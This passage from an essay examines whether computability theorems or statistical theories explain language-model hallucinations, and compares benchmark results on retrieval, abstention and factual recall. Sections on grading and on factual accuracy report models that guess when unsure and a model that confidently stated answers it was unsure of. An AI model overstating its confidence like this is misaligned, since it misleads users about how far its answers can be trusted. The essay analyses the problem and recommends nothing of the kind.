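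The theorem does not apply if the outside source gives correct answers whatever the truth is. The diagonal construction fixes the truth only after the model's output is settled, but here the output depends on the truth. Live sources such as thermometers and news sites are a little like this, because they can supply information that nobody could have put into the model in advance. The answer then no longer depends only on the question and the model's parameters. This is a good reason to use such sources, but they don't help with halting, because none of them can supply the answers to all halting questions.

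A model can also use a code interpreter to run a program for a billion steps, far more than it could follow in a chain of thought. It can then settle more halting questions, but not all of them, because the model and interpreter together have their own contrarian program. For a model with a database, the contrarian question would have to include the whole database as well as the model's two terabytes of parameters.

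Wang and colleagues make a much stronger claim for retrieval. They treat a system that looks things up as a machine with an oracle, and prove that for some set of correct answers, every ordinary model hallucinates but a model with the oracle never does. In the proof, the model passes each question to the oracle and repeats its answer. The model is always correct because they define the correct answer as whatever the oracle says, so a search engine's answer would count as correct even if it named Lyon as the capital of France.

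Their own experiment shows the difference between an oracle and a real retrieval system. They made up scientific facts, for example that an element called Aurorium is a superconductor at room temperature, and put 1,000 questions about them to a system based on the model Mistral-7B. They compared retrieval with further training on the facts, and with a hybrid that starts with retrieval and then trains the model on facts users often request.

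| System | Accuracy | Accuracy with 15% noise in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | About 98.6% | 76.5% |
| Further training only | About 81.0% | Not applicable |
| Hybrid | About 96.5% | 92.3% |

Retrieval was the most accurate method when the data were clean, but it still made about 14 errors in 1,000 questions, and it did much worse when some of the data were wrong. The theorem allows for neither kind of error. The experiment supports the ordinary view that looking things up helps if the source is good.

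A model that could consult a true oracle for halting would correctly answer every question about whether an ordinary program halts, which no computable tool can do. But it would still fail on some programs that consult the same oracle. As before, such a program could query the model about its own behaviour and then do the opposite of what the model predicts. Banerjee and colleagues make this point in their closing remarks and extend it to the emptiness problem, which is to decide whether a program accepts no input. So even an oracle would not be the "absolute" escape that Wang and colleagues describe.

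Wang and colleagues also propose a rule for high-stakes uses of AI, Computational Class Alignment, which requires a task's complexity to lie within the class of problems that the system can compute. This rule would be a poor guide in practice. Proving that programs do not crash is undecidable in general, but Claude did it for 239 test programs. Naming capital cities is about as easy as a computational task can be, but a badly trained model can still get them wrong. Wang and colleagues add that a system should abstain when a query exceeds its class, but a single yes-or-no question is never undecidable.

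### Are people exempt?

If no computable tool removes the limit, perhaps a person could. Turing (1950) discussed this possibility as the mathematical objection to thinking machines, which holds that mathematical logic reveals a disability in machines that people do not share. His example was the question of whether a given machine will ever answer "yes" to any question, which is another form of the emptiness problem. For any machine meant to answer such questions, one can describe a second machine about which it either gives a wrong answer or never answers.

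Turing accepted the mathematics but replied that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, so they have little reason to feel superior when a machine does. His third reply was that a person who finds a question one machine fails on has beaten only that machine, since another may be able to answer it. This reply again depends on the order of choice, because the machine is chosen first and then a question it fails on.

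Turing also distinguished errors of functioning, such as an electrical fault, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine works as designed but outputs something false. Hallucinations are mostly errors of conclusion. Turing expected the method of drawing conclusions from experience to "lead occasionally to erroneous results", which explains such errors without appealing to undecidability.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, defended the objection that Turing had rejected. His argument assumes a machine that can do simple arithmetic and never contradicts itself. Its possible outputs are the theorems of some formal system, so Gödel's method gives a sentence meaning, in effect, "This sentence is unprovable in the system". Because the system is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence, which is therefore true. Lucas concluded that we can see the truth of a sentence the machine cannot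 produce, and that minds are therefore not machines. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, recalled that Turing's theorem would have been easier to prove and more directly about machines, but that Gödel's offered something more.

The usual reply to Lucas, and the first objection that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is that we can know that the sentence is true only if we know that the system is consistent. We may be confident that a simple system is consistent, but we would have no way of telling for a program as complicated as a human mind would have to be. We do know that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, but the machine can typically prove that too. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf gave another well-known reply, that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. Whiteley, quoted earlier, doubted in *Minds, Machines and Godel*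 (1962) that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle the question.

The physicist Roger Penrose later developed a version meant to avoid the first reply. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of it. Suppose a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. I know that I am sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I can then see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, so F does not capture all my reasoning.

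The weak point is the premise "I know that I am sound". Mathematicians make mistakes, and sometimes believe false theorems for years. Even someone who never made a mistake might be unable to know it, just as ZF, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. So the contradiction may refute this premise rather than the claim that the mind is a machine. Most logicians reject both versions of the argument.

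Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, people might still be unable to answer some halting questions. For example, nobody knows whether the six-state machine Antihydra halts.

### Does the safety advice follow?

Xu and colleagues write that language models "cannot be used automatically in any safety-critical decision-making" without guardrails, knowledge bases, human control or other outside help. They say this follows directly from their result that models trained only on examples will hallucinate if used as general problem solvers.

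The fact that no language model can solve every computable problem does not imply that safety-critical decisions can't be automated, because each such decision is a particular task. A program that stops a pump when the pressure rises above a fixed threshold, for example, only has to compare two numbers. There is a formal world in which the pump should keep running at exactly those moments, but an engineer has no reason to care about it. Its existence is not enough to forbid automatic use, since the same reasoning would also rule out smoke alarms.

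The same reasoning would apply to the recommended safeguards. A guardrail is a program, so a model with a guardrail is still computable, and the two together fail on some truth. If human thought is computable, the same holds for a model with a human supervisor. If it is not, the theorem does not apply to the supervisor, but that would not show that the supervisor is reliable, since a coin toss in a physical device may not be computable either.

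Xu and colleagues also argue that people should stay involved because such decisions call for empathy and ethical judgement that may be very hard to compute. This claim about human values may be true, but it does not follow from diagonalisation.

The advice can still be good on other grounds. Suppose that a model makes a dangerous recommendation in 2% of cases and a doctor who reviews its work catches 90% of them. Dangerous recommendations then get through in 0.2% of cases. If the doctor has come to trust the model and catches only 30%, that rises to 1.4%, and the review is much less effective than it seems. A hospital would have to measure how often the model makes dangerous recommendations and how often doctors catch them, then compare the resulting rate with how often doctors make dangerous decisions without the model.

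## Do these theorems explain the errors models make today?

Some surveys use the diagonal theorems to explain the mistakes of real chatbots. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, infers from Xu and colleagues' Theorem 2 that hallucination is "a persistent challenge across a vast range of inputs for any LLM". Suzuki and colleagues deny that diagonal arguments explain practical errors at all. The theorem guarantees infinitely many errors under a specially constructed truth, but it doesn't explain why a chatbot would know Albert Einstein's birthday and invent one for someone less famous. Statistical theories explain this example better because they connect errors about a fact to how often the fact appears in the training data.

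### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider a model that generates statements without a prompt, after training on error-free documents. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn.

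The theorem applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. A language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, the same probability in real text. Training a model to predict text tends to make it calibrated.

Suppose ten training documents state the facts A, A, A, B, B, B, C, C, D and E. Two of the ten documents (20%) state a fact that appears only once. This share is the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next document will state a fact not in the data. The reasoning is that if we remove one of the ten documents at random, its fact will be missing from the other nine only if that fact is D or E, which has a probability of 20%.

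The facts in the data therefore make up only about 80% of real text, and a calibrated model must generate something else at least about 20% of the time. The data don't show which of these other statements are true. The fact that Ann had soup on Monday, for example, gives no clue to what Bob had. False statements of this kind far outnumber true ones, so almost all the new statements are false.

Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

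hallucination rate ≥ s − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n,

where s is the share of documents whose fact appears once, F is the number of facts, H is the number of possible false statements and n is the number of documents. For ten documents the last term is above 2, so the bound is useless. For a million documents it is 0.007. If s is 20% and there are a million falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at least 19.3% of the time. The bound assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the average one.

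The theory gives no statistical reason for models to make arithmetic errors or to get facts wrong when those facts appear many times in the training data. It also does not explain invented references, because most publications are mentioned repeatedly, on authors' websites, in catalogues and in other papers. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store every reference, and that looking references up in a database would help.

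*Innovation* (2026) points out that this theory has no notion of truth beyond what documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. This matters little for birthdays and lunches, because almost all unsupported statements about them are false. It matters more if a model can infer new facts.

### Recognising a false statement

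In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extend the theory to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". OpenAI released an earlier version as a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in September 2025.

They compare generating statements with recognising them. Suppose that someone shows a program a series of statements, of which half are valid and half are random errors, and it has to sort them. Any language model can do this by accepting a statement if the model's probability for it is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

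error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration.

For example, suppose a model knows nothing about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and the model rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore sorts half of the statements wrongly. With δ = 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7%.

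The inequality means that the known causes of bad sorting also cause errors in generation. One cause is the lack of a pattern, as with birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated model should be wrong about at least roughly 20% of birthdays, even if the data contain many examples of "I don't know".

A model can also make errors because it is the wrong kind of model for the task. Models of the 1980s often chose each word by looking only at the previous two. Such a model cannot complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" correctly, because the last two words are the same. It is wrong at least half of the time, whereas a model that uses the whole sentence can easily complete both. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK.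 The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and found the one D.

The preprint also lists computational hardness as a cause of errors, with the example of deciphering an encrypted message. This is close to the arguments about computing time, but the list also includes mistakes in the training data and questions unlike any in that data.

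### Grading that rewards guessing

These bounds apply to base models, which are trained only to predict text. Further training can make a model less calibrated and more willing to abstain. One example in the OpenAI preprint is a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" whenever neither can help. This system never hallucinates, but it can answer only a small range of questions. OpenAI accordingly told the public that hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

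In November 2026 Santosh Vempala, who worked on both papers, appeared to disagree. Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* quotes him as saying that hallucinations are inevitable "because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". The two statements are compatible if he meant models that remain calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues think models still guess because developers choose models by accuracy. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

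They tested a simple way to reduce errors on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The model answered each question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. The percentages below follow from the average scores they report.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
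| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high place on an ordinary leaderboard would leave it out. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. With open rubrics the check improved every model's score, whatever the penalty. (If there was no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

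Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for each error was three or nine points, even though the questions stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by abstaining every time. The experiment shows that ordinary grading discourages a remedy that works. It does not measure how many of today's errors are due to grading, which would require training similar models under different scoring rules.

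### Limits on memory and data

Besides their theorems about diagonalisation and halting, Mohsin and colleagues present two other limits. Lemma 1 is about description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes a model's answers. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible answer keys for 100 yes-or-no questions, but fewer than 2⁵¹ programs of up to 50 bits. So for almost all of the answer keys, every program of that length gets at least one answer wrong.

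This does not depend on undecidability, since a larger program could store any of the answer keys. Mohsin and colleagues also write that the error can exceed any threshold, which is impossible because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. A more careful count shows that if there are twice as many random yes-or-no facts as bits in the model, the model will almost certainly be wrong about at least 11% of them.

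However, large models have room for a great many facts. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so the birthdays of eight billion people, listed in a fixed order, would fit into 8.5 gigabytes, less than half a per cent of a two-terabyte model. Training stores facts much less efficiently than a list does, so capacity may still matter in practice, but the lemma does not establish how much.

Theorem 4 is about the number of training examples. For m unrelated yes-or-no facts, Mohsin and colleagues say that a model needs on the order of

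(m/ε²) × ln(m/δ)

examples to achieve an error rate of ε with confidence 1 − δ. For a million facts, a 1% error rate and 99% confidence, this comes to about 184 billion.

The proof is faulty because it treats a sufficient number of examples as a necessary one. Suppose each example is one of the facts, picked at random, with its correct answer. Then m × ln(m/δ) examples, or about 18 million, will include every fact with 99% confidence, and a model that memorised them would make no errors. The number of examples does have to grow with the number of facts, but undecidability plays no part here either, because the answers would fit into a table.

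### An auction inside the model

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) proves a different kind of impossibility result. It treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and competing to influence the answer. Ideally, the auction would have four properties.

- Every part reports its knowledge truthfully.
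- The answer is no more confident than the parts' knowledge justifies.
- Every part with relevant knowledge contributes.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the parts has all four properties when the parts all encode the same fact and compete to output it. The proof uses Green and Laffont's theorem from economics that, in general, the payments cannot add up to zero in auctions where truthful bidding leads to the best outcome.

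A second version is about probabilities. Suppose, for example, that two parts give the word that actually comes next probabilities of 90% and 40%. Their average forecast, 65%, has a logarithmic loss (a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts) of 0.43, while the average of their separate losses is 0.51. The combined forecast therefore does better than its parts do on average. This gap appears whenever the parts give the word different probabilities. A third version is about a similar gap in how transformers add up scores for possible next words.

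Karpowicz acknowledges that the results depend on how one divides a model into parts and what one attributes to each, and that the theorems do not prove any answer false. "Hallucination" here means excess confidence, which can accompany a correct answer. In one of Karpowicz's examples, a model has information that two countries held trade talks but none about the outcome, and it can report exactly that. Karpowicz considers this reply truthful but possibly unsatisfying, and it is not a hallucination in the formal sense. The theorems therefore describe a trade-off within a model and do not predict how often models are wrong.

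### How often are current models wrong about facts?

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests how well models recall difficult facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. Readers can calculate from the published scores how often some leading models were right and wrong in autumn 2026. The GPT-5.5 figure is from April 2026 and is based on an earlier set of questions, *AA-Omniscience*.

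| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 |

The models answered the remaining questions partially or not at all. Claude answered more questions correctly than Gemini but was wrong more than four times as often, because it usually guessed when it didn't have the answer. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), the best models scored only slightly above 0 in November 2025. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement since then is probably larger than the difference in scores.

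Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. It was about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September 2026, at 1% (Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*). A model that can answer few questions correctly can still get a rate this low by abstaining on almost all the others.

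The hallucination rates that companies report for their own models can depend heavily on the method used to measure them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's rate as 4.2% and a few hours later as 2%. The rate given for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time.

Models also make mistakes on easy questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of such questions that a model answers correctly on every attempt, and the best score is 92.4% (Rojas 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). A model that answers a question correctly on most attempts is evidently able to answer it, so its occasional errors need an explanation other than these theorems.

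### Do errors change as the theories predict?

If the statistical theory is right, models should make more errors about rare facts. Mohsin and colleagues report that less than 40% of GPT-4's statements about people with fewer than ten Wikipedia page views a day were accurate, compared with over 90% for very popular subjects. More data should help if it repeats facts that a model would otherwise see only once, but may not if it mostly adds new rare facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear only once stays the same as the collection grows.

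Retrieval should help with any fact that a reliable source records, however rare it is in the training data. It helped in Wang and colleagues' experiment with made-up facts. But models differ in how well they use sources. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives error rates for models that could search the web.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim |
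|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5, main version | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5, thinking version | 4.5% | 4.8% |

Penalising errors should lead to fewer wrong answers and more abstentions. In the SimpleQA experiment, models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher. Changes in training can also have the opposite effect. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. In tests of another model, Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. It could have avoided those errors by reporting its uncertainty.

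The computability theorems are compatible with all of these results, but they would also be compatible with the opposite ones. They apply equally to Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1, so they cannot explain why one is wrong about 5% of the time and the other 22%.

### What would count in favour of the computability explanation?

To test whether undecidability explains models' errors, one could compare their performance on questions about halting with their performance on decidable questions of the same length that people find equally hard. If models improved steadily on the decidable questions but stopped improving on the halting questions, undecidability would be a plausible but not certain reason. No published test appears to have found this pattern. The existing evidence points away from undecidability as the explanation, since Sultan and colleagues' models did well on termination and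 language models do worse than specialised programs on some decidable puzzles.

Researchers could build a model small enough to read its own contrarian program. This would be a good classroom demonstration, but the halting proof already guarantees that any answer the model is forced to give would be wrong, and the demonstration would not show how common such errors are.

The most relevant evidence would come from false answers that chatbots have given to real users. Researchers would have to find out how many concerned an undecidable class of questions, and then whether the model lacked a fact, made an ordinary slip, had too little computing time or faced a question constructed to contradict the model's own output. The halting proof forces only the last kind of error, and nobody seems to have identified one in ordinary use. Tests such as SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience cannot reveal any, because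 every question in them has a known answer that a database could hold.
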